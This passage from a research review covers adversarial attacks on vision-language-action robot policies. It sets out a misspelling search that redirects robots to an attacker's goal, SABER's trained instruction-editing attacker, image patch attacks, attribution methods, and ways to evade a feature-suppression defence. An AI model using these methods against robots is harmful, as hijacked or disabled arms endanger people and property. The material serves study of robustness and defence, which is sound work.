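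Their search uses the policy itself as a reference. For a given image, let A_b be the policy's action under the original instruction, A_t its action under a plain instruction for the attacker's goal, and A its action under a candidate edit. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the attacker computes

d_t = ‖A − A_t‖² / ‖A_b − A_t‖²

d_b = ‖A − A_b‖² / ‖A_b − A_t‖²

and prefers edits for which d_t is small and lies below d_b. The candidates include misspellings and changes to spacing or punctuation. The attacker runs up to 16 of the best candidates as complete rollouts, adds the images from some of those rollouts to the scoring set, and repeats this up to eight times. After a success, the attacker undoes every edit that turns out to be unnecessary.

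On LIBERO, the search redirected 82.8% to 97.5% of cases, depending on which of nine VLAs it attacked. Successful edits changed 3.4 characters on average. These rates cover only cases in which the policy could do both tasks when given plain instructions. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran the search on a real SO-100 arm with three VLAs and report that success at the original task collapsed there too.

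Unlike most of the attacks on images, this one has a random control. On LIBERO-Goal, random edits that met the same conditions redirected π0.5 in 11.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for the full search. So accidental misspellings rarely send the robot to a particular wrong destination.

Scoring candidates only on a fixed set of images redirected 54.8%. An edit that changes the first movement also changes every image that follows, so a score from recorded images describes situations the robot may never reach. Puthumanaillam and colleagues make this precise with a bound. Let δ_K be the distance, after K steps, between the attacked rollout and one that reaches the attacker's goal, and let ε_k be the difference between the attacked action and the goal-directed action in the state the attacked robot has reached at step k. Then

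δ_K ≤ L · Σₖ α^(K−1−k) · ε_k

where L measures how strongly actions affect the state and α how much a gap grows or shrinks from one step to the next. In the earlier example of an arm that closes a fifth of the distance at each step, α is 0.8, so early differences fade. If α is above 1, early differences count most.

### Tracing the misspelled word

Puthumanaillam and colleagues used activation patching on π0.5 to find out how an edit takes effect. They restored one token at one layer at a time and measured the change in the first few actions. Restoring the misspelled destination made the actions less like those for the attacker's goal, while restoring ordinary words such as "put" had little effect.

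This confirms that the misspelling acts through the destination's internal representation. The comparison with other words is less informative than it looks, because the attacker changed only the destination. The other words enter the network with the same vectors in both runs, so restoring them can do little, at least in the first layers. A different attack might work through the verb.

One defence, correcting the spelling before the text reaches π0.5, cut the attack's success rate on LIBERO-Goal from 95.1% to 31.8%. Another, replacing the instruction with the nearest command on a fixed list, cut it to 7.4%. The list works only for a robot with a limited set of known tasks, and it also reduced the policy's successes on clean instructions by about 6%.

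### SABER: an attacker without gradients

The search by Puthumanaillam and colleagues accepts gradient-based suggestions but doesn't need them. They don't report results with and without these suggestions, so their study leaves open how much gradients help. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, did without gradients altogether. (This is not the group behind *Beyond Patch Removal*.)

SABER's attacker is a language model with 3 billion parameters that uses a set of tools to edit instructions. Wu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on rollouts of π0.5. It earned a reward when the robot completed a task with the original instruction but failed with the edited one, minus a penalty for large edits. They then tested it on six VLAs with three new tasks per suite, for a total of 15 rollouts per suite for each VLA. The table shows success rates averaged over the six VLAs.

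| Suite | Original instruction | Edited instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| Goal | 100% | 51.1% |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| Average | 93.9% | 73.3% |

Most of the damage is on the Goal suite, where the scene is the same for every task and only the text determines what to do. In the other suites, a policy can often infer the task from the scene, so it can succeed while making little use of the words. This would fit other evidence that these policies often replay learned movements.

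Some of the failures on Goal may come from robots correctly following an instruction for a different task, so the edits may not be strictly adversarial either. SABER limits how much text the attacker can change but not what the new text can mean, and after training the attacker mostly changed whole words.

SABER's results are hard to reconcile with the redirection study. On LIBERO-Object, Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that π0.5 reached the attacker's goal in 96.8% of cases when they simply asked for it. If that result holds, SABER's attacker could have made nearly every rollout fail by naming another object in the scene. Yet π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of SABER's Object rollouts both with and without the edits. The sample is small, and SABER's attacker may not have known which other objects were there, but the gap is wide enough to justify an independent test of the redirection attack.

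### What a gradient saves

The attacks on text suggest that an attacker can do a lot of damage by watching rollouts, or with even less information. With SABER's editing tools but no training on rollouts, GPT-5 mini lowered success by 14.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for SABER's trained attacker. Over 60 rollouts, the difference is about one successful rollout. Averaged over three attack goals, GPT-5 mini changed more than twice as many characters as the trained attacker, so training mainly made the edits smaller.

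A gradient can still reduce the number of trials an attacker needs. It helps most when the attacker may write anything, as in GCG, because there are too many possible strings to try. If the edit must be a small misspelling of one word, the attacker can test a good share of the candidates directly.

It remains unclear how many trials a gradient saves. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report about 42 policy queries per successful attack on π0.5 in LIBERO-Goal and say that this includes all rollouts. But π0.5 computes a new action chunk every five steps in their tests, and it took about 105 steps per Goal task in SABER's tests, which would be about 21 queries per task. Checking that the policy can do both tasks would then use all 42 queries, so the true number must be higher. A fair test would give two attackers the same candidates and the same number of rollouts, and let only one of them rank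 the candidates by gradient.

### Attribution patching in π0.5 and GR00T

Gradients can also estimate where inside a network a word takes effect. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) did this for two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Both models generate actions by flow matching in a separate module, the action expert, which receives information about the image and instruction from a vision-language model.

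The researchers took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, substituting more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions such as left and right, naming objects not in the scene, and deleting the instruction entirely. They then used attribution patching, a gradient approximation of activation patching, to estimate how restoring the original activations in each layer of the action expert would change the flow-matching loss, measured against the recorded action. A negative score means restoring the layer brings the prediction closer to that action.

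Synonyms and mentions of absent objects had little effect on either model, while reversed directions and missing instructions had much more. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers, where the action expert takes in the text. Reversed directions had some of the largest effects there but hardly changed the overall pattern of similarities between internal representations. An attacker who looks for the largest change in representation, as EDPA does with image tokens, could therefore miss a wording change that strongly affects the action.

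When "right" replaces "left" in the instruction, a good policy should depart from the recorded action, so a strong reaction to a reversed direction is not in itself a weakness. The weak reaction to absent objects is more worrying, since it suggests that the policy carries on with a familiar task whatever object the instruction names. But Wulff and Cangelosi measured errors on recorded images and ran no rollouts, so their results don't show how often the robot would fail.

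### Checking the estimate

Wulff and Cangelosi then did exact activation patching on some layers. The table shows how well the estimates agreed with the exact effects. Pearson correlation measures whether the values rise and fall in proportion, and Spearman correlation measures whether they come in the same order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
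| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Attribution patching was an excellent substitute for computing exact effects in GR00T but was nearly useless in π0.5. With reversed directions, the estimates for layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5 were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates were thus at least 38 times too small in magnitude and had the wrong sign, much as in the example with F(e) = 2e − e², where a large step reversed the sign.

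Wulff and Cangelosi found the worst errors in π0.5's early layers. They suggest that a change in an early layer passes through more of the network before it reaches the output, so nonlinear effects can build up more. But elsewhere in the paper, they say that the early layers agreed reasonably well and the later ones worse for every corruption except reversed directions.

Depth also can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates worked well in GR00T, whose action expert has 32 layers. π0.5's action expert shares its attention layers with the language model, while GR00T's reads the text through separate layers. This could matter, but the models differ in many other ways, and Wulff and Cangelosi treat any link to architecture as a hypothesis. Averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean activations, as in integrated gradients, would test whether curvature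 causes the errors in π0.5. If the new estimates matched the exact effects, the cause would be the long jump between those activations.

Anyone who uses such scores to find weak points therefore has to check them on each model, because good agreement on GR00T does not show that the scores are reliable on π0.5. For example, Wulff and Cangelosi report that π0.5 reacts more to changed verbs than to changed nouns, but this finding rests on attribution patching, which failed the check on that model.

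The check should also include layers with low scores. Wulff and Cangelosi used the attribution scores to help choose layers for exact patching, so they could have missed a layer that mattered but scored near zero. For whole layers, the approximation hardly seems worth that risk. Exact patching of all 32 layers in GR00T's action expert takes 32 extra runs of that module per example, which is practical for a few hundred examples. The approximation saves far more computation when scoring thousands of individual features, but checking all of them exactly is then impractical.

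## Masking and replacing inputs to test which ones cause failure

In interventional attribution, the researcher hides or replaces part of the input and measures how the robot's action or the task outcome changes. Attention and gradient maps drawn over a camera image can mislead because they don't show what the robot would do without a given region. Wulff and Cangelosi found that, for π0.5, a gradient estimate of what matters inside the policy can also have the wrong sign.

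### What attention and gradient maps leave open

*WorldGuide* (2026), which trains VLAs with the help of a learned world model, takes its attention maps as proof of "strong immunity to visual distractor noise" because they give little weight to wall tiles, countertops and clutter. But an input with a small attention weight can still have a large effect, so showing immunity would require changing the clutter and rerunning the robot. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) is more careful and treats an attention map only as a record of where the action decoder reads from.

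Attention maps take almost no compute to produce and are often roughly right, so they are a reasonable hint about where to look. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) analysed LIBERO-Long rollouts in *VLA-Trace*. The image square that OpenVLA's action tokens attended to most was on the robot or a task object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5.

A weakness of interventions is that their results can depend on the choice of replacement. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues used a hand-built network whose correct baseline they knew, a very dark grey with RGB values (20, 20, 20). Integrated gradients and occlusion both passed a faithfulness test with that baseline but failed with pure black, which looks almost the same.

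Nobody knows in advance which features a trained network relies on, so researchers usually check an attribution map by deletion or insertion. Deletion removes the highest-scoring features first and measures how quickly the output falls. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds the features back in the same order. A faithful map should produce a steep change in both tests, but the output may also change because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

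Zhang and colleagues reproduced this effect by building a version of their network that reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They then ranked attribution methods using the deletion and insertion tests and compared each ranking with the true one. With the effect present, the rank correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion. Their networks had no attention layers, but trained policies also react to unfamiliar images, so deletion and insertion tests on a VLA probably have the same problem.

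### Blurring random parts of the image

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, applied interventions to π0.5. (This is not the group behind *AttributionLab*.) They define an Interventional Significance Score (ISS) for each input token i, which measures how much the policy's distribution over actions changes when an average token replaces it:

ISSᵢ = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | Xₜ) ‖ π(· | Xₜ with token i replaced) ) ]

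Here Xₜ holds the image and instruction tokens at time t. π0.5 does not directly output the probabilities in this formula, so Zhang and colleagues assume that actions scatter around a mean μ with the same fixed spread σ in every direction. The formula for KL then becomes

KL = ‖μ − μ̃‖² / 2σ²

where μ̃ is the mean after the replacement, so the squared change in the predicted action can stand in for KL. The assumption fails when a task allows several good movements. If the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, blurring a poster on the wall might switch it from left to right, which changes the action a lot without affecting the task. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and restrict the score to situations with one dominant movement.

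In practice, they blur parts of the camera images instead of replacing tokens. A random mask on a 7 × 7 grid keeps each cell sharp with probability p = 0.3 and blurs the rest. They run the policy with N = 100 such masks and compute

Sᵢ = Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) · ‖aₖ − a‖² / ( N(1 − p) )

where a is the action for the clean image, aₖ is the action under mask k, and mᵢₖ is 1 if mask k leaves region i sharp. Sᵢ is the average change in the action over the runs that blur region i. Because the masks blur each region together with many different others, the score can give credit to two cameras that show the same bowl, which hiding one camera at a time cannot do.

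As printed, the formula does not subtract the average change over the runs that leave region i sharp. Suppose only one of the 49 cells matters, and blurring it produces a squared change of 1. That cell scores 1, but every other cell scores 0.7, because 70% of the runs that blur it also blur the important one. The important cell ranks first, but the map is nearly flat. If a different cell mattered instead, the resulting map would still have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with this one.

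Zhang and colleagues compared ISS with two scores that take little compute to get from π0.5's vision encoder: the attention each image token receives and the length of its vector. They added noise to irrelevant regions and measured the cosine similarity between each method's maps before and after. The similarity was 0.995 for ISS, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for vector length. With maps this flat, 0.995 may be weak evidence of stability, and vector length scored higher. They still prefer ISS because they report a smaller action error for it than for vector length (0.002 against 0.011). But the noise changes the policy's action by the same amount whichever method produces the map, so that difference is not evidence for ISS.

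Their other comparison is more informative. In 1,000 episodes, they altered the texture of irrelevant regions, warped them or blurred blocks of them. They reasoned that a faithful map should change most when the action changes most. Depending on the kind of alteration, the correlation between the change in the map and the change in the action was 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for vector length. ISS had an advantage because its formula contains the action, whereas the attention came from an encoder that processes the image before the instruction or the action is involved. Attention from the action tokens, or a gradient of the action, would have been a stronger baseline. ISS is also slow, taking 5.2 seconds per map, about 66 times as long as computing an action.

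### Reliance on the background and failure in new scenes

From these scores, Zhang and colleagues compute a Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR), the share of the most influential pixels that lie on irrelevant parts of the scene. The simulator sorts pixels into three groups: the robot, the task's objects and supporting surfaces, and "nuisance" regions such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. With H for the 10% of pixels that score highest,

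NMR@10 = average of |H ∩ nuisance| / |H|

If 30 of the 100 most influential pixels lie on the wall, the ratio is 0.3. The idea behind it is that a perfect policy π* would lose nothing if it ignored the nuisance pixels:

π*(a | whole image) = π*(a | robot, task objects and supports)

That is reasonable for a shadow, but less so for an unrelated object that stands in the arm's way.

After fine-tuning on 18 simulated tasks, π0.5 was tested on those tasks and 23 new ones, with the objects in new positions. It succeeded in 59.1% of trials on the trained tasks and 24.0% on the new ones. Over all 41 tasks, each run with five random seeds, the success rate had a correlation of −0.77 with NMR@10, which measures how strongly the background influences the robot's actions. The robot therefore tended to succeed less often on tasks where the background influenced it more.

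But the correlation reflects both how well the policy copes with new scenes and how hard each task is. π0.5 never put a ring on a peg or cups on a holder, although it had trained on both tasks, yet it took a USB stick out of a computer in 98.4% of trials without training on that task. Small objects may also be harder to handle, and they leave more of the image to the background, which would raise NMR even for a random map. Comparing NMR with the background's share of the image would show how much this matters. The effective sample is also smaller than the 205 data points, because many tasks had nearly the same success rate with every seed.

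According to the lay summary of *Embodied Interpretability*, robots that relied more on irrelevant details were less successful in new environments. But all the results come from a single fine-tuned policy, so the experiment compared tasks rather than robots. A better test of whether the ratio predicts failure would measure it in familiar scenes, then change only the background and check whether success rates drop most on the tasks with the highest ratios.

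### Effects on one action and effects on the task

A region can strongly affect the next action without mattering much for the task. The arm in the earlier example closes a fifth of the distance to its goal at each step. Suppose it has to be within 0.5 cm of an object to grasp it. If hiding one region causes a 3 cm error ten steps before the grasp, the error shrinks to 3 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.3 cm, and the grasp succeeds. If hiding another region causes a 1 cm error just before the grasp, the grasp fails. Ranking the regions by how much hiding them changes the action would put the harmless one first.

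The same caution applies to *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026), which estimates how the camera images affect the current action and uses the estimate to adjust actions as the robot works.

Kim and Park avoid the problem in *IMPACT-VLA* by rerunning the whole task. They start from one successful rollout of OpenVLA-OFT and divide it into phases where the movement changes abruptly. For a possible boundary c, with n₁ steps before it and n₂ after it, they compute for each action number

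C(c) = √( n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) ) · | mean before − mean after |

Kim and Park keep the strong peaks and move each one to the nearest step at which the policy computes a new action chunk. Most tasks have four or five phases. In every phase, the policy receives four inputs: the outside camera, the wrist camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. They treat one input in one phase as a block, so a task with five phases has 20 blocks.

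Removing a block means replacing that input during that phase, for example with an average image or an empty instruction. The robot then continues from the state it reaches, with new camera images. With 20 blocks, estimating the Shapley values from 128 random orders takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 rollouts per task, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

In 25 of the 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important input changed between phases. In the Goal tasks, the instruction mattered early, and the wrist camera and robot state became more important later. In the Object tasks, the wrist camera was important early and the outside camera towards the end.

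Kim and Park checked their ranking by deleting and inserting up to five blocks and measuring task success. Higher numbers in the table mean that deleting the top-ranked blocks reduced success more, or that keeping only those blocks preserved more of it.

| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
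| Change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by the change in the next action worked much better than chance but worse than ranking them by the outcome of the task. Removing one block at a time achieved about the same deletion scores as Shapley values, so the simpler method may be enough if the goal is only to find which input to remove. Insertion scores were low throughout because the robot rarely succeeded with only five blocks intact.

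These tests use the same replacements as the attribution, so the policy's reaction to unfamiliar inputs could make the ranking look more faithful than it is. However, the ranking stayed fairly similar across different replacements. When Kim and Park used grey, blurred or noisy images in place of the average image, the rank correlations between the resulting scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

### Inputs that make up for each other

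Kim and Park also measured whether two blocks from different phases depend on each other. With V for the success rate and S for the other blocks left intact, the interaction between an earlier block i and a later block j is

I = V(S ∪ {i, j}) − V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S ∪ {j}) + V(S)

averaged over different sets S. If either of two inputs is enough for the task, success is 1 with one or both and 0 with neither, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive value means that the inputs help more together than their separate effects would suggest.

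About 31% of the pairs had a negative interaction. In these pairs, the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was intact and 0.082 when it was missing, about 3.3 times as much. A negative interaction means that the later block matters more without the earlier one, so selecting these pairs guarantees the direction of the difference. In new runs on 38 of the negative pairs, the average interaction was still negative but small, at −0.066. For 52 positive pairs it was 0.182.

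Measurements of the gripper's path also show that a robot can move differently without failing. In the negative pairs that Kim and Park followed up, replacing the earlier input moved the gripper steadily away from its original path, with the average distance growing from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm. Yet in 62.5% of the cases they analysed, the later input compensated for the loss without bringing the gripper back to that path. Scoring an attack by deviation from the planned path would count much of this as damage, although the robot had found another way to do the task.

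### Blocking attention inside the network

Shi and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens by setting the corresponding weights to zero, while the remaining weights still added up to 1. The table shows success rates in 200 rollouts per suite.

| Policy | Blocked connection | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| π0.5 | Actions to text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
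| π0.5 | Actions to image | 0% | 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Image and text to each other | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Image and text to each other, and actions to text | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA | None | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA | Actions to text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Actions to image | 44.0% | 32.5% | 16.0% | 1.0% |

On Goal, where only the instruction determines the task, π0.5 still succeeded in 96.5% of rollouts when its action tokens could not attend to the text. The instruction must have reached them through the image tokens, which exchange information with the text before π0.5 generates an action. Blocking that exchange as well cut success to 10.5%, about what a robot would achieve by picking one of the ten tasks at random. Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a path from image to action, which limits the role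 of language, but these results suggest that the instruction still guides the action through the image tokens. A map of attention from actions to words would miss most of that influence.

In OpenVLA, visual information may reach the action tokens through the text tokens, which come after the image tokens and so can carry information from them. That would explain why the policy still completes some tasks when its action tokens cannot attend to the image, but none when they cannot attend to the text. The text also includes a fixed prompt around the instruction, so this result does not show how much OpenVLA relies on the instruction's words.

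Blocking a connection can cause failures for reasons other than lost information. On Long, π0.5 failed every time when Shi and colleagues blocked only the exchange between image and text, but succeeded in 71.5% of rollouts when they also kept the action tokens from attending to the text. If the policy had failed for lack of information, removing more would not have helped. Text that had not mixed with the image probably led the policy to the wrong actions. Shi and colleagues caution against equating failures under blocked attention with natural failures in unfamiliar scenes.

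### Hiding the object, the arm or the background

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues covered parts of the camera image throughout the rollout with the surrounding background colour, with black or with a coarse mosaic. The table shows the resulting drop in average success rate over the four suites, in percentage points.

| Hidden region | Filled with | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
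| Target object | Background colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| Target object | Black | 46 | 16 | 47 |
| Gripper | Background colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| Gripper | Black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Whole robot | Background colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| Whole robot | Black | 14 | 66 | 9 |
| Background | Black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Background | Mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The fill used to mask part of an image can reverse a test's conclusion. Hiding the gripper with the background colour lowered π0.5's performance by 53 points, but hiding it with black lowered it by only 7, probably because a black shape still shows where the gripper is. Testing only black would have suggested that π0.5 hardly needs to see its gripper. Blacking out the background also lowered performance far more than turning it into a mosaic, either because the policies use the rough layout of the scene or because a black background looks unfamiliar to them.

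Hiding the whole robot removed nearly all of OpenVLA's success with either filling. This is better evidence than an attention map that OpenVLA relies on seeing its arm, which is an assumption behind VLA-Hijack. It is also consistent with Wang, Li and Xu's finding that attacks were weak when they kept the patch from changing the arm's features. OpenVLA-OFT lost at most 18 points, as its wrist camera and the robot's own state provide other information about where the arm is. An attack that works by hiding the arm should therefore do much less harm to OpenVLA-OFT, but this may not hold for attacks that add a false arm.

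### Occlusion maps of attacked images

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) drew attribution maps before and after attacking four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of how their surroundings change and use it to choose actions. The agents are not VLAs and take no written instruction. In a simulated reaching task, Zhang and colleagues perturbed the 20th frame of a rollout using five attack losses, with the perturbations bounded by ε = 0.06. They then computed an occlusion map of each image, scoring every region by how much the agent's action changed when that region was covered.

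The attacked frames look almost the same as the clean one, but their occlusion maps differ. The target's average share of the total score across the four agents fell from 3.4% to 2.3%. The centre of the map moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacks change which parts of the image affect the action.

That is true of the attacked frame, but occlusion scores depend on the input in any network that is not a plain sum of its inputs. The comparison also has no maps for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to an optimised attack. The map can only be computed after the attack, so an attacker cannot use it to choose where to attack.

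The clean maps are more useful for testing whether an agent focused on its target is harder to attack. Dreamer-Pro's map had the largest share of its score on the target (3.7%), and Dreamer-Pro was the least robust agent over the benchmark's 20 tasks. R2-Dreamer's map had the smallest share (3.0%), and R2-Dreamer was the most robust. The maps come from a single frame, so this may be a coincidence, but it doesn't support the idea that focusing on the target helps.

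### Natural failures and optimised attacks

A policy that relies on the wallpaper may fail when someone repaints the wall. However, a patch on the wall is not necessarily the best attack, because an input's contribution and leverage can differ, as in the four-input example.

None of these papers tests whether an attribution score predicts where an optimised attack will succeed. The noise, warps and blurred blocks in *Embodied Interpretability* are random. Kim and Park replace whole inputs, and Shi and colleagues hide regions or block attention. *ARB4WM* optimises its attacks but uses the maps to describe the attacks' effects rather than predict them.

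Results from *TAPDreamer* suggest that a low interventional score is weak evidence that a region is safe from attack. Random patterns in the corners did little harm, so the corners would probably get a low score, but optimised patches there made every rollout fail.

High-scoring regions might still be useful targets for an attacker who can change only a small part of the image. One could test this by computing ISS on clean frames, picking regions of equal size with high, low and randomly chosen scores, and optimising the same attack separately in each region, then comparing failure rates over several optimisation runs. To test NMR, one could restrict an attack to background pixels and run it on several versions of a policy with different ratios. If attackers can exploit reliance on the background, success should fall further from its clean level in the versions with higher ratios.

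## Tracing an attack through the policy's internal features

Covering parts of the image shows which parts a policy relies on, but not how a disturbance gets from the camera to the arm. To trace this path, researchers examine the policy's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. An attack changes thousands of numbers in these vectors, and a single number rarely means anything by itself. Some groups therefore break the vectors into features that are easier to interpret. Others use activation patching to find which parts of the vectors carry the attack's effect.

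### Sparse autoencoders

A layer can represent more quantities than it has numbers by giving each quantity its own direction, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them again. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use one that turns an activation vector h into feature activations α and rebuilds the vector from them:

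αᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1. Training adjusts w, b, c and u to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original. The second penalizes active features, so nearly all features are zero at any moment. Training uses only activations recorded during rollouts, requires no labels, and leaves the policy unchanged. For an OpenVLA layer with 4,096-number vectors, Ahmed and colleagues trained 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active at a time. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations.

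An autoencoder can reconstruct a policy's activations closely and still lose information the policy needs to complete its task. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced π0.5's activations with reconstructions while the policy ran. When they averaged the vectors of the 50 action tokens before reconstruction, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoder explained more than 95% of the variance. With each token reconstructed separately, π0.5 still succeeded in 81% of rollouts.

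### Naming features after movements

In a language model, a researcher can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it. With a robot policy, the researcher has camera frames instead, and these have so much in common that it is easy to see a pattern where there is none. Ahmed and colleagues therefore fixed a list of concepts beforehand for their method, MIND. Some concepts describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the coming action, such as "gripper closes next". The simulator then labels each frame with the concepts that apply.

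A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases where the feature fires, and the feature fires in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. Suppose a feature fires on 200 frames, and the gripper closes next in 190 of those frames and in 1,000 frames overall. The two shares are 95% and 19%, so the feature passes. It must then pass the same test on episodes that weren't used to choose the name.

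Swann and colleagues had earlier trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They concluded that most features encode memorised training sequences, because those features fire in only a few episodes or scenes. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann's team classed at most 10% of features as general, and fewer than 0.5% on OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these results to the method, which averaged all tokens in a frame and relied on people to name the features.

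Their own results on OpenVLA differ less than this suggests. At most 59 of the 16,384 features (about one in 280) kept their names in new starting positions. The rest may be memorised, or they may be general features that match no concept on the list. Far more features were given names on π0.5.

Features are named for when they are active, which doesn't show whether the policy uses them. To test whether it does, Ahmed and colleagues clamped one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value and let the robot run. On OpenVLA, clamping had the effect predicted by the feature's name for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping other features hardly changed it.

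### Suppressing a feature that responds to patches

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to defend π0.5 and SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters. They averaged the image and instruction token vectors at each step into one vector, h̄, and trained a TopK autoencoder on the averages from clean rollouts. The autoencoder for π0.5 has 2,048 features, 12 of which are active at a time.

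To find a feature that responds to attacks, they ran ten further rollouts, one per task, and switched a UADA patch on and off at random. They then searched several layers and chose the feature whose activation had a correlation above 0.6 with the patch's presence in the most rollouts. Because the tasks differed, a feature that responded to the patch in only one scene would not have been chosen.

During a rollout, a linear probe first estimates from h̄ at an early layer whether a patch is in view:

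p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h̄ + b)))

If p exceeds a threshold, the defence subtracts part of the chosen feature from the vector hᵣ of every token r:

hᵣ ← hᵣ − λ·z·d

Here z is the feature's activation computed from the average vector, d is the feature's direction, and λ is the suppression strength, usually 0.2 to 0.3. The method requires training the autoencoder and the probe, but not retraining the policy.

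The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Long. In the intermittent attacks, the patch appears for 3 or 10 intervals of 10 frames each. "Always on" means the suppression runs without the probe.

| Attack | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, defended | π0.5, always on | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defended | SmolVLA, always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% | 41.4% | 36.6% | 19.0% |
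| UADA, 3 intervals | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% | 18.6% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| UADA, 10 intervals | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| UADA, every frame | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Picture of a gripper, 3 intervals | 30.4% | 46.4% | 0% | – | – | – |
| Picture of a gripper, 10 intervals | 4.4% | 33.6% | 0% | – | – | – |

The defence recovers little against UADA. Its best result, on π0.5 with ten intervals, regains 6.4 of the 28.4 points lost to the attack. The other three gains against intermittent UADA patches are small enough to be due to chance. The defence does not help when the patch stays in view throughout, as a printed patch usually would. Clean performance was unchanged on π0.5 and fell by 4.8 points on SmolVLA, though that drop could also be due to chance.

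The defence did much better against an ordinary picture of a gripper, for which Horiba and colleagues trained a new probe. That picture also did more harm than the optimised patch, which fits the earlier finding that a second robot arm in view badly disrupts π0. (They optimised the UADA patch against only one of the seven action numbers, so a stronger patch was probably possible.)

Averaging may explain why the gains against UADA are so small. Suppose a patch adds 1 along the feature's direction to 13 of 256 tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by only 0.05. Even at full strength, subtracting 0.05 from every token leaves 95% of the disturbance where the patch is and adds a small error to the 243 clean tokens. The method would suit a disturbance that has spread evenly over the tokens by that layer.

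The results without the probe also show that the feature is active during normal work, not just during attacks, and that the policy uses it for something. Suppressing it lowered π0.5's success from 54.4% to 35.2%. If the feature were inactive on clean frames, z would be zero and the suppression would have changed nothing.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Horiba and colleagues made one UADA patch per model and used it throughout, so they tested the defence only against the patch they had used to build it. They report no test against an attacker who knows the defence and leave unseen attacks to future work.

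The probe seems easy to evade. It flagged 82% to 85% of patched frames in the main tests and fewer than 1% of clean ones. In tests with other patches, it flagged every frame with random noise but only 5.7% of those with a plain white square. It may therefore be reacting to a speckled texture, which an attacker could avoid by making the patch smoother, as Yin and Zhang did for a different reason. An attacker with the model's weights could also add the probe's output to the loss. Keeping that output low imposes only one linear condition on a vector of 2,048 numbers, so the patch could still change the vector in many other ways, including harmful ones.

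An attacker could exploit the defence with a patch of random noise. Such a patch does fairly little harm to most policies, but it would keep the suppression switched on, and suppression alone lowers π0.5's score by about 19 points on clean images.

### PASA-KV: choosing which layers to attack

An attacker can use internal scores too. *PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to choose which layers of a world action model to attack. (This group did not write *Beyond Patch Removal* or *SABER*.) The main target is FastWAM, whose action tokens read the camera image through keys k and values v in each of 30 layers. The attacker optimises a patch to change the keys and values at a few chosen layers as much as possible.

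A large change need not reach the action. If an action token has query q and attention weights aⱼ, and y is what it reads from the image, small changes in the keys and values alter y by
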